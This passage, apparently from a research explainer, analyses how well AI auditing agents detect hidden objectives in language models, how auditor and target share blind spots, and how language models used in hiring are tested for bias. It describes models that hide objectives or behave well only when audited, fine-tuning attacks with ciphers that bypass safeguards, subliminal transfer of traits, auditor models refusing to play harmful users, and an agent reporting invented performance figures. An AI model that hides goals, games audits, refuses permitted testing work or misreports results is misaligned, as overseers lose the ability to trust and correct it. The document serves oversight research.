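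| Chance of detection | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (one investigator run) | 0.9% | 8.8% | 47% |
| 22.2% (AuditBench's hardest targets) | 0.8% | 8.0% | 44% |
| 42% (combined investigators) | 0.6% | 6.1% | 37% |
| 91% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8% |

The starting probability has a much larger effect than the audit unless the detection rate is very high. Nobody has measured how common hidden objectives are in ordinary models, so the 10 per cent is only an illustration.

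The 42 per cent is also uncertain. It comes from a single target whose training data described its habits, so it may be too high for other models. But the chance of noticing that something is wrong may be well above 42 per cent, because an auditor who found only that a model adds chocolate to savoury recipes would not call the result clean, even though this finding would not win the game. On the other hand, if half of the models with a hidden objective recognised the audit and behaved perfectly during it, the detection rate would fall to 21 per cent and the final probability would be about 8 per cent.

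The assumption of no false alarms is also generous. AuditBench's agent has to submit ten guesses whatever it finds, so it can never return a clean result. If an audit wrongly flagged 20 per cent of harmless models, the probability of a hidden objective after a clean result would rise only from 6.1 to 7.5 per cent. But about four out of five alarms would be false, because the audit would flag 180 models without a hidden objective and 42 with one.

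A single clean audit would need a detection rate of about 91 per cent to lower the probability from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. With a detection rate of 42 per cent, a second clean audit would lower it from 6.1 to 3.6 per cent, and five clean audits in total would bring it below 1 per cent. The figures for repeated audits hold only if each audit has a fresh chance of finding what the others missed.

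## Whether an auditor model shares the weaknesses of the model it audits

Repeated audits add little if they all miss the same faults. Auditing agents are especially prone to this problem because the auditor and its target are both language models and may have learned from much of the same text. The auditor could therefore be worst at finding the faults its target is most likely to have.

Suppose two auditors each miss a share m of faults. The share that both miss is:

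both miss = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

ρ is the correlation between two auditors' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the auditors always miss the same faults. If each auditor misses 30 per cent of faults and their misses are independent, both miss the same 9 per cent. If the correlation is 0.5, both miss the same 19.5 per cent (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7).

Correlation between audits also makes clean results less informative. If a model had a 10 per cent chance of having a hidden objective, two clean audits that each detect 42 per cent of such objectives would lower that chance to 3.6 per cent if they were independent. With a correlation of 0.5, they would lower it only to 4.8 per cent.

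Suppose an auditor model and its target would each get 20 per cent of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the auditor is also wrong on 20 per cent of the questions the target gets wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the auditor is wrong on 60 per cent of those questions.

An auditor could share a weakness with its target in four ways:

- It may not think of the fault, so it never tests for it.
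- It may see the faulty output and judge it acceptable.
- The same input may mislead both models.
- Both models may have acquired the same objective in training.

Only the first of these has evidence from experiments that compared auditors. The rest of the evidence comes mostly from grading, question answering and training experiments.

### Which models have audited which

Claude models have done much of the published auditing. In several audits, the auditor and the target came from different companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own tests on the other's models (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). Egler, Schulman and Carlini looked for harmful fine-tuning in OpenAI's models (2025, *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*). Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues used Petri to test the same two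 targets with two auditors (2026, *Audit tools of the trade*). Anthropic also used two auditors when it compared Claude Mythos Preview with other companies' models, according to the summary page *Petri*.

| Audit | Auditor | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's investigator, 2025 | A Claude model | A version of Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Bowman and colleagues, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Four OpenAI models and two Claude models |
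| Egler and colleagues, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3 and Qwen 2.5 72B | Fine-tuned GPT models |
| AuditBench, 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Versions of Llama 3.3 70B |
| Mythos Preview comparison, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Claude Mythos Preview and other companies' models |
| Slater and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash |

The auditor and targets in AuditBench are more closely related than they appear in the table. Half the targets learned their behaviour from conversations that Sheshadri and colleagues used a Claude model to write.

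Auditing games also don't test faults that the auditor shares with the target, because researchers plant the fault only in the target. Chocolate in a savoury recipe looks odd to a Claude auditor, but if ordinary training had given both models the same tendency to add it, the auditor might not report it. The success rates from these games are therefore weak evidence of how well auditors find faults that both models have.

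### Failing to think of the fault

Two experiments varied the auditor's family while keeping the targets fixed, but neither separates the effect of family from the effect of skill.

Egler and colleagues studied a service that lets customers fine-tune a company's model on their own data. A customer could use it to remove the model's safeguards with training data in which each line looks harmless on its own. An auditor model could read the data and question the model before and after fine-tuning. It then gave a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran 20 audits of each of eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuned models.

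All the targets were OpenAI models, and so was one of the auditors, o3. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of audits of harmless models, o3 detected 16.6 per cent of attacks and Claude Sonnet 4 detected 20.3 per cent. Each auditor ran 160 audits of attacked models, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Qwen, made by Alibaba, was the worst of the three at triggering visible signs of the attacks. If sharing a developer with the target were the main handicap, Qwen should have done better than o3, so the auditor's skill probably mattered more.

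Repeated runs of a single model did not all fail on the same cases. When another copy of Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed ten audits and could investigate further, the detection rate rose from 20.3 to 50.7 per cent. If the ten audits had failed independently, at least one would have detected the attack about 90 per cent of the time. That figure is only loosely comparable with 50.7 per cent, because some attacks were much harder to detect than others and the reviewing copy could reject a correct report.

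The experiment by Slater and colleagues is closer to a test of shared blind spots because one of the models, Grok 4.5, audited itself. The auditors tried to provoke three kinds of bad behaviour in coding agents, but only two of these behaviours allow a comparison between auditors. Sycophancy meant supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user, and reward hacking meant using an unintended workaround on an impossible task. Three judge models from other developers scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning more of the behaviour. Each figure below is an average over 20 audits.

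| Behaviour | Auditor | Grok 4.5 as target | DeepSeek V4 Flash as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.35 | 5.70 |
| Sycophancy | Grok 4.5 | 2.35 | 7.40 |
| Reward hacking | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.70 | 1.68 |
| Reward hacking | Grok 4.5 | 4.78 | 3.85 |

The sycophancy scores fit the idea that an auditor overlooks weaknesses it shares with its target. Grok drew out more sycophancy than GPT-5.6 did when auditing DeepSeek, but less when auditing itself. The pattern held when the auditors received a real codebase for inspiration, and when they received transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour. The reward hacking scores do not fit, because Grok drew out more reward hacking than GPT-5.6 did from both targets, and its lead was slightly larger when it audited itself.

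One model auditing itself on two behaviours cannot settle the question. Grok's way of applying pressure may just happen to work well on DeepSeek. A proper test would have several models audit themselves and one another, then check whether they find fewer problems in models from their own family than their general auditing skill would predict. No published audit in the table does this.

Details of the set-up had larger effects than the choice of auditor. When GPT-5.6 audited Grok for reward hacking, adding transcripts and a description of a related benchmark raised the average score from 1.70 to 6.12. The description alone produced most of the increase across the four pairs of models. An auditor from any company may therefore fail to provoke a fault because nobody has described the fault well. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditor models before a full study.

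### Judging a faulty answer acceptable

An auditor model has to recognise the faults it provokes. Research on language models as judges is relevant here, although it mostly concerns answers to exam questions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

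κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. If the accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and each question has k options, it is:

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

The first term covers questions that both models get right, and the second covers questions on which both choose the same wrong option. If two models are each right on 70 per cent of four-option questions and their answers are independent, they should agree on 0.49 + 0.09/3, or 52 per cent. If they actually agree on 76 per cent, κ is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A value of 0 means they agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

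The full version, called CAPA, uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its final answer. It also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. A measure that recorded only right or wrong would count two models that were always wrong as identical, even if they never gave the same answer.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges had no answer key, so they relied on their own knowledge. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84, partly because the more similar models were also more accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges.

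In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41 per cent of the time and the Llama model 51 per cent.

Earlier studies by Liu and colleagues and by Panickssery and colleagues found that models favour their own outputs. Goel and colleagues, who cite both studies, found that models acting as judges also favour other models that make similar mistakes. This suggests that preventing a model from grading itself is not enough to avoid the bias.

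Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong:

| Data | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Some pairs of models gave almost identical wrong answers. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

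They also tested using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Such a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it made the same mistake itself, so it tends to overrate models that are less accurate than it is. It underrates more accurate models because it marks their right answers as wrong on questions it gets wrong. An older model that audits a more capable successor might therefore raise many false alarms and still miss the errors the two models share.

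Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues saw this in 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. If the trend has continued, today's models would be less independent judges of each other than the models of early 2025 were.

Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of the trend. If 5 per cent of the recorded answers are wrong, they could account for up to an eighth of the recorded errors of a model that scores 60 per cent, and up to half of those of a model that scores 90 per cent. Two strong models that both gave the true answer to such a question would be recorded as making the same mistake.

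Neither study tested auditing. A judge in these experiments read an answer once and marked it, whereas an auditing agent can ask again, change the question or run the code. The results apply more directly to the judge models that score finished audit transcripts, as in Petri.

### Being misled by the same input

There is less evidence that one input can mislead both auditor and target. Research cited by Goel and colleagues found that model judges tend to favour long answers and options in certain positions. A target that had learned to write at length because a reward model scored long answers highly could get a high score from a model judge for the same reason.

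Someone could also write text to mislead the auditor. Egler and colleagues suggest that an attacker might add training examples that describe the data as harmless and tell the reader to ignore any signs to the contrary. Their attempts to distract the auditor failed, though they think a more skilled attacker might succeed.

In other cases, the auditor could interpret text that would mislead simpler checks. One attack fine-tuned the target to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, learned the cipher from a few training examples, used it to ask for bomb-making instructions and decoded the reply. Before fine-tuning, the target had responded to the message with confusion.

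The auditor did worst on an attack whose training data consisted only of numbers written by a misaligned model, with nothing harmful in them that a reader could find. In one report, the auditor gave the target a risk score of 6 on the grounds that requests phrased like the training data might get round the safeguards. But on a test of harmful requests, the target misbehaved 4.33 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 5.33 per cent before fine-tuning.

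### Acquiring the same objective

The numbers attack relies on an effect called subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it continue sequences of random numbers. They keep only the replies made up entirely of numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on them. In some cases, the student then answers "cats" much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

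If a harmful objective passed between models in this way, an auditor could have the same objective as its target, and nobody could tell by reading the training data.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the student's weights, a common method called LoRA, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the opening instructions. In one test, the share of a Qwen student's answers that named wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent when the instructions matched those used in training. Without instructions, the share was only 12.9 per cent.

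Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated output, is usually much weaker between model families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. After training on them, a student model with the same base model named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, compared with a few per cent for a Llama student. The Llama student had named cats in none of 1,000 answers before training, so a little of the preference did seem to transfer.

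Skills, as well as preferences, can pass between models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student's accuracy at counting letters rose by as much as 32.5 percentage points, to 59.8 per cent, after training on text from a more capable teacher with the same base model. A student from another model family stayed at about 9.5 per cent, although it could reach 80.9 per cent with direct training on the task.

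One explanation is that training on the teacher's text works much like adding a steering vector for the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that such vectors most reliably helped a model predict text that it had written itself. The trait's traces in apparently unrelated text are therefore partly specific to the model.

Transfer does not always require a shared base, however. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), preferences passed between small models with different starting weights and training texts. The student models learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next tokens, which contain more information than the text itself. Draganov and colleagues, cited in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found transfer between model families when the training data was ordinary language instead of numbers.

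None of these experiments involved an audit. An auditor doesn't update its weights when it reads a target's replies, so it can't acquire the target's objective this way during an audit. The two could share an objective before the audit if a developer builds both from a base model that already has it, or trains one on text written by the other. A shared preference doesn't necessarily stop an auditor from reporting it. For example, an auditor with a preference for cats might still report that the target mentions them constantly.

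### Auditors that refuse to play harmful users

Safety training can make a model worse at testing other models for misuse. To find out whether a target would help a criminal, the auditor has to play the criminal convincingly. *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, July 2026) warns that auditor models may refuse to do this in the most dangerous scenarios, which makes targets look safer than they are.

An auditor's refusals can greatly distort the target's score. Suppose a target would comply with 30 of 100 harmful requests, but the auditor refuses to send 40 of the 100. If the refused requests are typical of the whole set, the target complies with 18 of the remaining 60. Counting the refused requests as safe results gives a compliance rate of 18 per cent instead of 30. Leaving them out gives the correct rate here, but the result would be too low if the auditor refused the requests the target was most likely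 to comply with.

Other researchers have also encountered refusals. Egler and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4 as their auditor because Claude Opus 4 would not engage with content about certain weapons or with explicit ciphers. In the study by Slater and colleagues, safeguards on GPT-5.6 blocked requests in a test of whether the target would follow harmful instructions. The safeguards blocked requests when the auditor invented the scenario on its own or from transcripts, but not when it worked from a real codebase. The researchers had to exclude GPT-5.6 from their analysis of that behaviour. They also replaced their first judge, Claude Sonnet 5, because it often refused to score transcripts.

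A developer can avoid much of this problem by auditing with a version of its model that lacks the usual refusals, as Anthropic did in its broad audit of OpenAI's models with a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 4. Outside auditors usually can't get such versions, and Slater and colleagues expect refusals to become a bigger problem for independent researchers.

### Auditors from another developer

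The benefit of using an auditor from another company depends on the type of weakness the models might share. Kim and colleagues found that having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on the leaderboard. Most of the above-chance agreement remained even when the models came from different companies. Changing developer would probably help more against a shared objective, since subliminal learning is much weaker between model families.

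In Anthropic's broad audit, part of its 2025 exchange with OpenAI, Claude models created the conversations and a Claude model scored them, usually without being told which model had written the replies. Anthropic still concluded that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as its own models or better. Any bias towards Claude was therefore too weak to put Claude first, though a neutral judge might have found a larger gap in favour of OpenAI's models.

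Testing another company's models also introduced new errors. Anthropic had built its text-based tool-use system around Claude, and the OpenAI models were less familiar with it. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6 per cent of transcripts. Some of Anthropic's other scenarios targeted known problems in Claude, so they may have been less suited to finding problems specific to GPT models.

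In the most complicated scenarios, which were about deception and self-preservation, the auditor often failed to set up the situation as intended, and the judge often lost track of the consequences of the target's actions. Bowman and colleagues did not publish scores for these scenarios. Another company's auditor would not necessarily have done better, because these failures came from the complexity of the task.

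Two auditing methods also gave different results for o3. In the broad audit, o3 resisted misuse better than most of the other models. Anthropic then ran its investigator 50 times on each model, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor and only a simple instruction to look for concerning behaviour, and o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models. A different method can therefore reveal something the first audit missed, even when the auditor comes from the same model family.

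An auditor model can share its target's weaknesses even when an independent organisation runs the audit. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, in May 2026. According to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute had already used an early version of the tool to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. But an outside group that runs Petri with a Claude auditor on a Claude target faces the same risk of correlated errors as Anthropic. The version of Petri released with the handover makes it easier to change the auditor separately from the target.

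Several audits now use judges from more than one developer. For Claude Mythos Preview, judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored each transcript, and Anthropic averaged their scores. Averaging reduces a bias that only one judge has, but not an error that all three make. If all three score a faulty answer as good, their agreement may only make the wrong score look more reliable.

### Checks that do not rely on the auditor's opinion

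Some tools make an audit depend less on the auditor's judgement. Egler and colleagues gave their auditor a tool that ran a fixed benchmark of 330 harmful requests and returned the share of harmful replies. The auditor could add any trigger or cipher it had found in the training data to the requests. The tool raised the detection rate from 20.3 to 47.7 per cent, and the auditor still wrongly flagged the model in only 1 per cent of audits of harmless models. The auditor no longer had to invent the requests or estimate the rate of harmful replies from a few conversations, but it still had to find the trigger, and another language model decided which replies were harmful.

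Other checks need no model to judge the result. If a target reports that its code works, software can run the code on tests that the target has not seen. Likewise, comparing scores for paired applications would test whether the hiring model favours praise for the supplier. Such checks are useful for confirming a fault, but only after someone or something has suspected it.

Human review helps because people learn from different experience than language models do and may notice problems that the models share. Human reviewers have biases too, and Goel and colleagues mention research in which human judges shared some of models' preferences for long answers or for answers in certain positions. If reviewers read only the transcripts that the auditor flags, they may never see a fault that it classifies as normal.

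A random sample of unflagged transcripts would reduce this dependence. If a fault appears in 2 per cent of them, a person who reads 100 has an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one example (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87). If it appears in 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 10 per cent. The sample can't reveal a fault that no conversation provoked, so the reviewer also needs some freedom to invent new scenarios.

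### What a fairness toolkit shares with its target

A fairness toolkit shares no weights with the target, and it can't favour text that resembles its own, refuse an unpleasant test or acquire a hidden objective. But it often uses data and labels from the same source as the target's training data, so the two can share an equally serious error. In the study of health costs and health needs, for example, an audit against the algorithm's own label, health costs, would have missed nearly all the bias.

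A second toolkit would reproduce the same error from the same table, so an independent check needs labels from a different source, such as interviewers who have not seen the original ratings.

A toolkit that uses a language model to supply missing labels could also have an auditor model's weaknesses. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with a person's. Two models of average accuracy from different companies tended to differ from the human ratings in similar ways, with a correlation of about 0.65 between their differences. Some of this correlation may reflect errors in the human ratings, because if the person rated a résumé too harshly, both models would appear too generous.

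Suppose the imagined company replaces its interview panel with a language model that repeats 60 per cent of the hiring model's mistaken rejections and gets every other label right. The hiring model rejected 10 of 50 suitable men and 20 of 50 suitable women. The new labels would wrongly describe 6 of those men and 12 of those women as unsuitable:

| | Suitable men invited | Suitable women invited | Equal opportunity difference |
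|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from the interview panel | 40 of 50 (80%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | −0.20 |
| Labels from the language model | 40 of 44 (91%) | 30 of 38 (79%) | −0.12 |

The language model repeats the same share of the hiring model's mistaken rejections for men and women. The toolkit's arithmetic is correct, but the measured gap shrinks by two-fifths, and the hiring model appears more accurate for both sexes. Independent interviews with a sample of applicants would reveal the problem, because the interviewers would find some of the supposedly unsuitable applicants suitable.

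## Combining both methods to test language models for unfair decisions

Both methods can test a language model that screens job applications, and each can make up for a weakness of the other. An agent can propose a bias that nobody thought to list, and a statistical test can then check whether the bias is real without relying on the agent's judgment.

### From text to decisions

A toolkit needs a decision for each applicant, but a language model produces text, so the simplest solution is to ask for one word. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of applicant profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or white name, and told each model to answer "yes" or "no". Software took the first "yes" or "no" in each reply as the decision and excluded replies with neither.

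Both rules can distort an audit. A reply such as "I see no problem, so yes" would count as a rejection. Excluding unclear replies can hide a difference in treatment if a model avoids answering more often for one group. Suppose a model invites 50 of 100 men to an interview and rejects the other 50, but invites 40 of 100 women, rejects 40 and gives no clear answer about 20. Without the unclear replies, the invitation rate is 50 per cent for both sexes, although fewer women get an interview.

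A one-word answer also omits the model's reasons and doesn't show how close the decision was. Comparing group averages then hides some of the name's effect, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the study, invited only the white-named applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The gap in invitation rates is therefore 2.1 percentage points, but the name changed the decision in 5.8 per cent of pairs. If the two counts had been equal, a toolkit would have found no disparity, as with the small loan program that Themis tested.

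In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) varied only the applicant's name on each résumé and had four models write nearly a million summaries. Three sentences of each summary stated facts, and the fourth judged how well the applicant suited the job. The name hardly affected the facts but had more effect on the judgement, mostly in a small share of extreme cases. When a language model made hiring decisions from the summaries, these differences made its decisions less stable but did not consistently favour any group, so an audit of group averages could miss them.

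### LangFair, a toolkit for language models

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) at the healthcare company CVS Health developed LangFair, which calculates fairness statistics from a language model's responses. The user supplies prompts from the intended application, because results from general prompts may not represent that use. LangFair needs only the text of the responses, so it also works with commercial models.

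If the responses are yes-or-no decisions, LangFair compares selection rates and error rates between groups, as a difference or a ratio. It has other measures for free text and recommendations:

| Risk | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Toxic language | A classifier scores each response from 0 to 1 |
| Stereotypes | Counts of stereotyped words that occur together with words for a group, or a classifier's score |
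| Different text for different groups | Changes to the words for race or gender in a prompt, then a comparison of the two responses' sentiment and wording |
| Different recommendations for different groups | The same changes, then a comparison of the recommended items |

Users can add words for other attributes. They can also generate several responses to each prompt, since a model's answers vary. An example in the companion paper, *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024), uses 25.

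The sentiment comparison would probably miss the paragraphs that describe men as future managers and women as helpful colleagues, because both descriptions are positive. Nghiem and colleagues used VADER, which is also LangFair's default sentiment tool, and the average scores for different groups of names differed by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, even though the wording varied. Comparing the wording directly is more sensitive, but two responses to the same prompt can also differ. Nghiem and colleagues therefore measured how much summaries varied between two runs with the same name, and checked whether they varied more when the name changed.

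LangFair would not test whether the hiring model favours people who praise the supplier, unless the user thought of that possibility.

### Biases that a model proposes and a test confirms

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such possibilities. They looked for attributes that affect a model's decisions but that the model does not cite in its written reasoning. They tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. For hiring, the process worked as follows:

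1. Software sorted 1,336 applications into ten groups of similar texts and selected three from each. OpenAI's o3 read these 30 applications and listed attributes that might affect a decision. It never saw the target's responses.
2. Another model edited applications to make two versions, one with more of the attribute and one with less. A further model rejected attributes whose edits changed something else as well.
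3. The target decided on both versions. The software dropped any attribute that the target cited as a reason in more than 30 per cent of the relevant responses.
4. A statistical test determined whether the remaining attributes affected decisions.

The researchers used McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs where the two decisions differ. If b pairs favour the first version and c favour the second, a common form of the test is:

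χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

An attribute with no effect should produce roughly equal numbers of each. The larger χ² is, the less likely chance is to explain the difference.

To limit false alarms from testing so many attributes, the researchers used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance level of 0.05 by the number of tests. With 90 tests, the threshold is about 0.0006, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5 per cent. They began with 200 applications for each attribute and doubled the number at each stage. They stopped early if the evidence was very strong or if a significant result had become very unlikely, which saved about a third of the model calls.

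For hiring, o3 and the later checks reduced 260 proposed attributes to 90. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the target, the pipeline dropped 65 of these because the model cited them openly. Another 19 had no significant effect, and the remaining six were versions of gender or race. The other targets had between one and six reported biases.

Five of the seven models favoured women in hiring, and five favoured applicants with names or other details associated with Black people. QwQ-32B also favoured Spanish speakers, although the job description did not mention languages. In loan decisions, some models favoured formal writing or fluent English. Across the three tasks, the effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points.

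A third of the confidence intervals for these effects include zero, even though every reported bias passed the corrected test. This is probably because the interval method treats the two paired versions as unrelated samples.

To test the pipeline, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply a secret bias in 40 cases, and the pipeline detected the bias in 34. But they chose these biases from attributes that the pipeline had already proposed. The result therefore measures how well the testing stages work, not how often o3 would propose the right attribute.

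A company checking for unfair decisions should also change the third step, because an openly stated reason can still be unfair. In one hiring test, fluent English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 percentage points, far more than any bias in the published results. The pipeline filtered it out because 79 per cent of the target's relevant responses cited it.

### Bias that appears with realistic instructions

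The result of a paired test applies only to the instructions used in the test. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first used short hiring instructions that warned against discrimination. The gap in interview rates between Black and white applicants was below 2 percentage points for all four open-weight models. When the researchers added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants.

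The models' biases favoured Black and female applicants. Three commercial models had gaps of 6 to 9 points when the instructions described the company Meta. Asking them to reason before deciding removed the gaps, but they returned when the instructions also said to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Averaged over four versions of the warning against discrimination, the largest gap was 12 points, but it reached 15 with some individual versions.

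The models' reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender. The model's reasoning never mentioned either.

Newer models may be less biased. Gao and colleagues found no significant race or gender gap for GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026. The 12 other models they tested that were released since 2024 either favoured Black-named applicants or had no significant race gap. But they used one short set of instructions that did not describe company culture or limit how many people to accept, so their result does not rule out bias in more realistic conditions.

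Karvonen and Marks also reduced the bias by editing the open models' activations. They found a direction for race by averaging the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, then taking the difference. They did the same for gender. At every token and layer, they then changed each activation as follows:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the activation and u is the direction, scaled to length 1. The product v·u is the activation's position along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If the averages are 4 and 2, b is 3. The edit then moves every activation to 3 along that direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, so the model can't use this direction to tell the groups apart.

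The edit usually reduced the bias to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when race was apparent only from a college affiliation, although the researchers had found the direction using other texts. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B.

The method requires access to the model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks could not apply it to the commercial models. It also requires someone to name the attribute first, so removing the directions for race and gender would not necessarily affect a preference for people who praise the supplier.

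### Agents that run fairness tests

Agents can also carry out the fairness analysis. *FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to automate the development of fairer models, and reports better performance with less need for expertise.

Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, asked two agents to build classifiers that detect skin cancer. They varied how much the instructions mentioned fairness, with seven runs for each version. The results for one agent, AIDE, were:

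| Instruction | Programs that correctly monitored fairness across skin tones |
|---|---|
| No mention of fairness | 0 of 7 |
| "Be fair towards skin tone" | 0 of 7 |
| Minimise the performance gap between light and dark skin | 3 of 7 |
| The same, with suggested methods | 7 of 7 |

Even the programs in the last row did not make the classifier fairer. They often gave some skin tones more weight in training, but performance on the darkest skin often remained close to random guessing. In some runs, a bug stopped every program from working, and AIDE still wrote a report with invented performance figures. An auditor can avoid invented figures by taking the results from the software instead of the agent's report. The agents used OpenAI models from 2025, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

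In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) use language-model agents to write matching résumés for fictional applicants and fixed software to calculate nine measures. The researchers, most of whom work at the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, built their own software because AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas aren't designed for paired data. In their example, 86 of 90 results passed and four needed investigation. One of the four concerned the neutral résumés, so it was not evidence of bias.

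The agents sometimes asked a question instead of writing a résumé, and the software answered with a prepared reply. A more serious problem is that every altered version in Yashwant and colleagues' example changes at least two characteristics, although they describe changing one at a time. The version whose rankings moved most described an older woman with a disability, while the neutral version described a young man without one. Statistics can show that the ranking changed but not which of these three differences was responsible.

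### A combined audit of the hiring model

Suppose an agent reads 30 applications to the imagined company and proposes 20 possible biases, including that the hiring model marks down people with career gaps. Asking the model about career gaps would be a poor test of this. In *BiasLab* (2026), ten language models leaned towards agreeing that people with employment gaps perform as well at work as others, but this doesn't show how the models would treat such applicants in a hiring decision.

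The agent next takes 400 applications that it did not use to form the idea, and writes two versions of each, one with an 18-month gap and one without. Adding a gap must either reduce the applicant's experience or move the start of their career back, which makes them seem older. The agent should write both kinds of pair and test them separately, because less experience could explain an effect only in the first kind, and greater age only in the second.

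Suppose both kinds give similar results, and one gives these:

| | Invited with a gap | Rejected with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Invited without a gap | 150 | 46 |
| Rejected without a gap | 14 | 190 |

The model invites 49 per cent of applicants without a gap and 41 per cent of the same applicants with one. McNemar's test gives (46 − 14 − 1)²/60 = 16.0. A value this large would occur by chance about 6 times in 100,000, well below the corrected threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Treating the two versions as separate groups of 400 people would give a probability of about 0.02, which is too high to detect the effect at that threshold.

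To find out who bears the cost, the company turns to its records. Of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who applied last year, the model invited 500 and 350. Career gaps appear in the applications of 100 men and 300 women. The company removes the gaps from these 400 applications and runs the model again:

| | Men invited | Women invited | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original applications | 500 | 350 | 0.70 |
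| Gaps removed | 508 | 374 | 0.74 |

The penalty the agent found is real, and women lose three times as many invitations to it as men do. But removing it narrows the gap between men and women by only 16 invitations out of 150, or about a tenth, and the model still fails the 80% rule. The company therefore needs to look for other causes.

The résumé study *Quantifying the Impact of Human Capital, Job History, and Language Factors* (2021) lists maternity leave, medical problems and imprisonment among the causes of long gaps, so people with disabilities may be affected as well as women.

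The agent's mistakes can affect some steps of this audit but not others:

| Step | How the agent could make the result wrong |
|---|---|
| Proposing biases | It may not think of the bias that matters |
| Writing the pairs | It may change something else as well as the gap |
| Counting decisions and running McNemar's test | It can't, if separate software does this and the agent can't change the records |
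| Correcting for the number of tests | It may leave out hypotheses that it tested without success |
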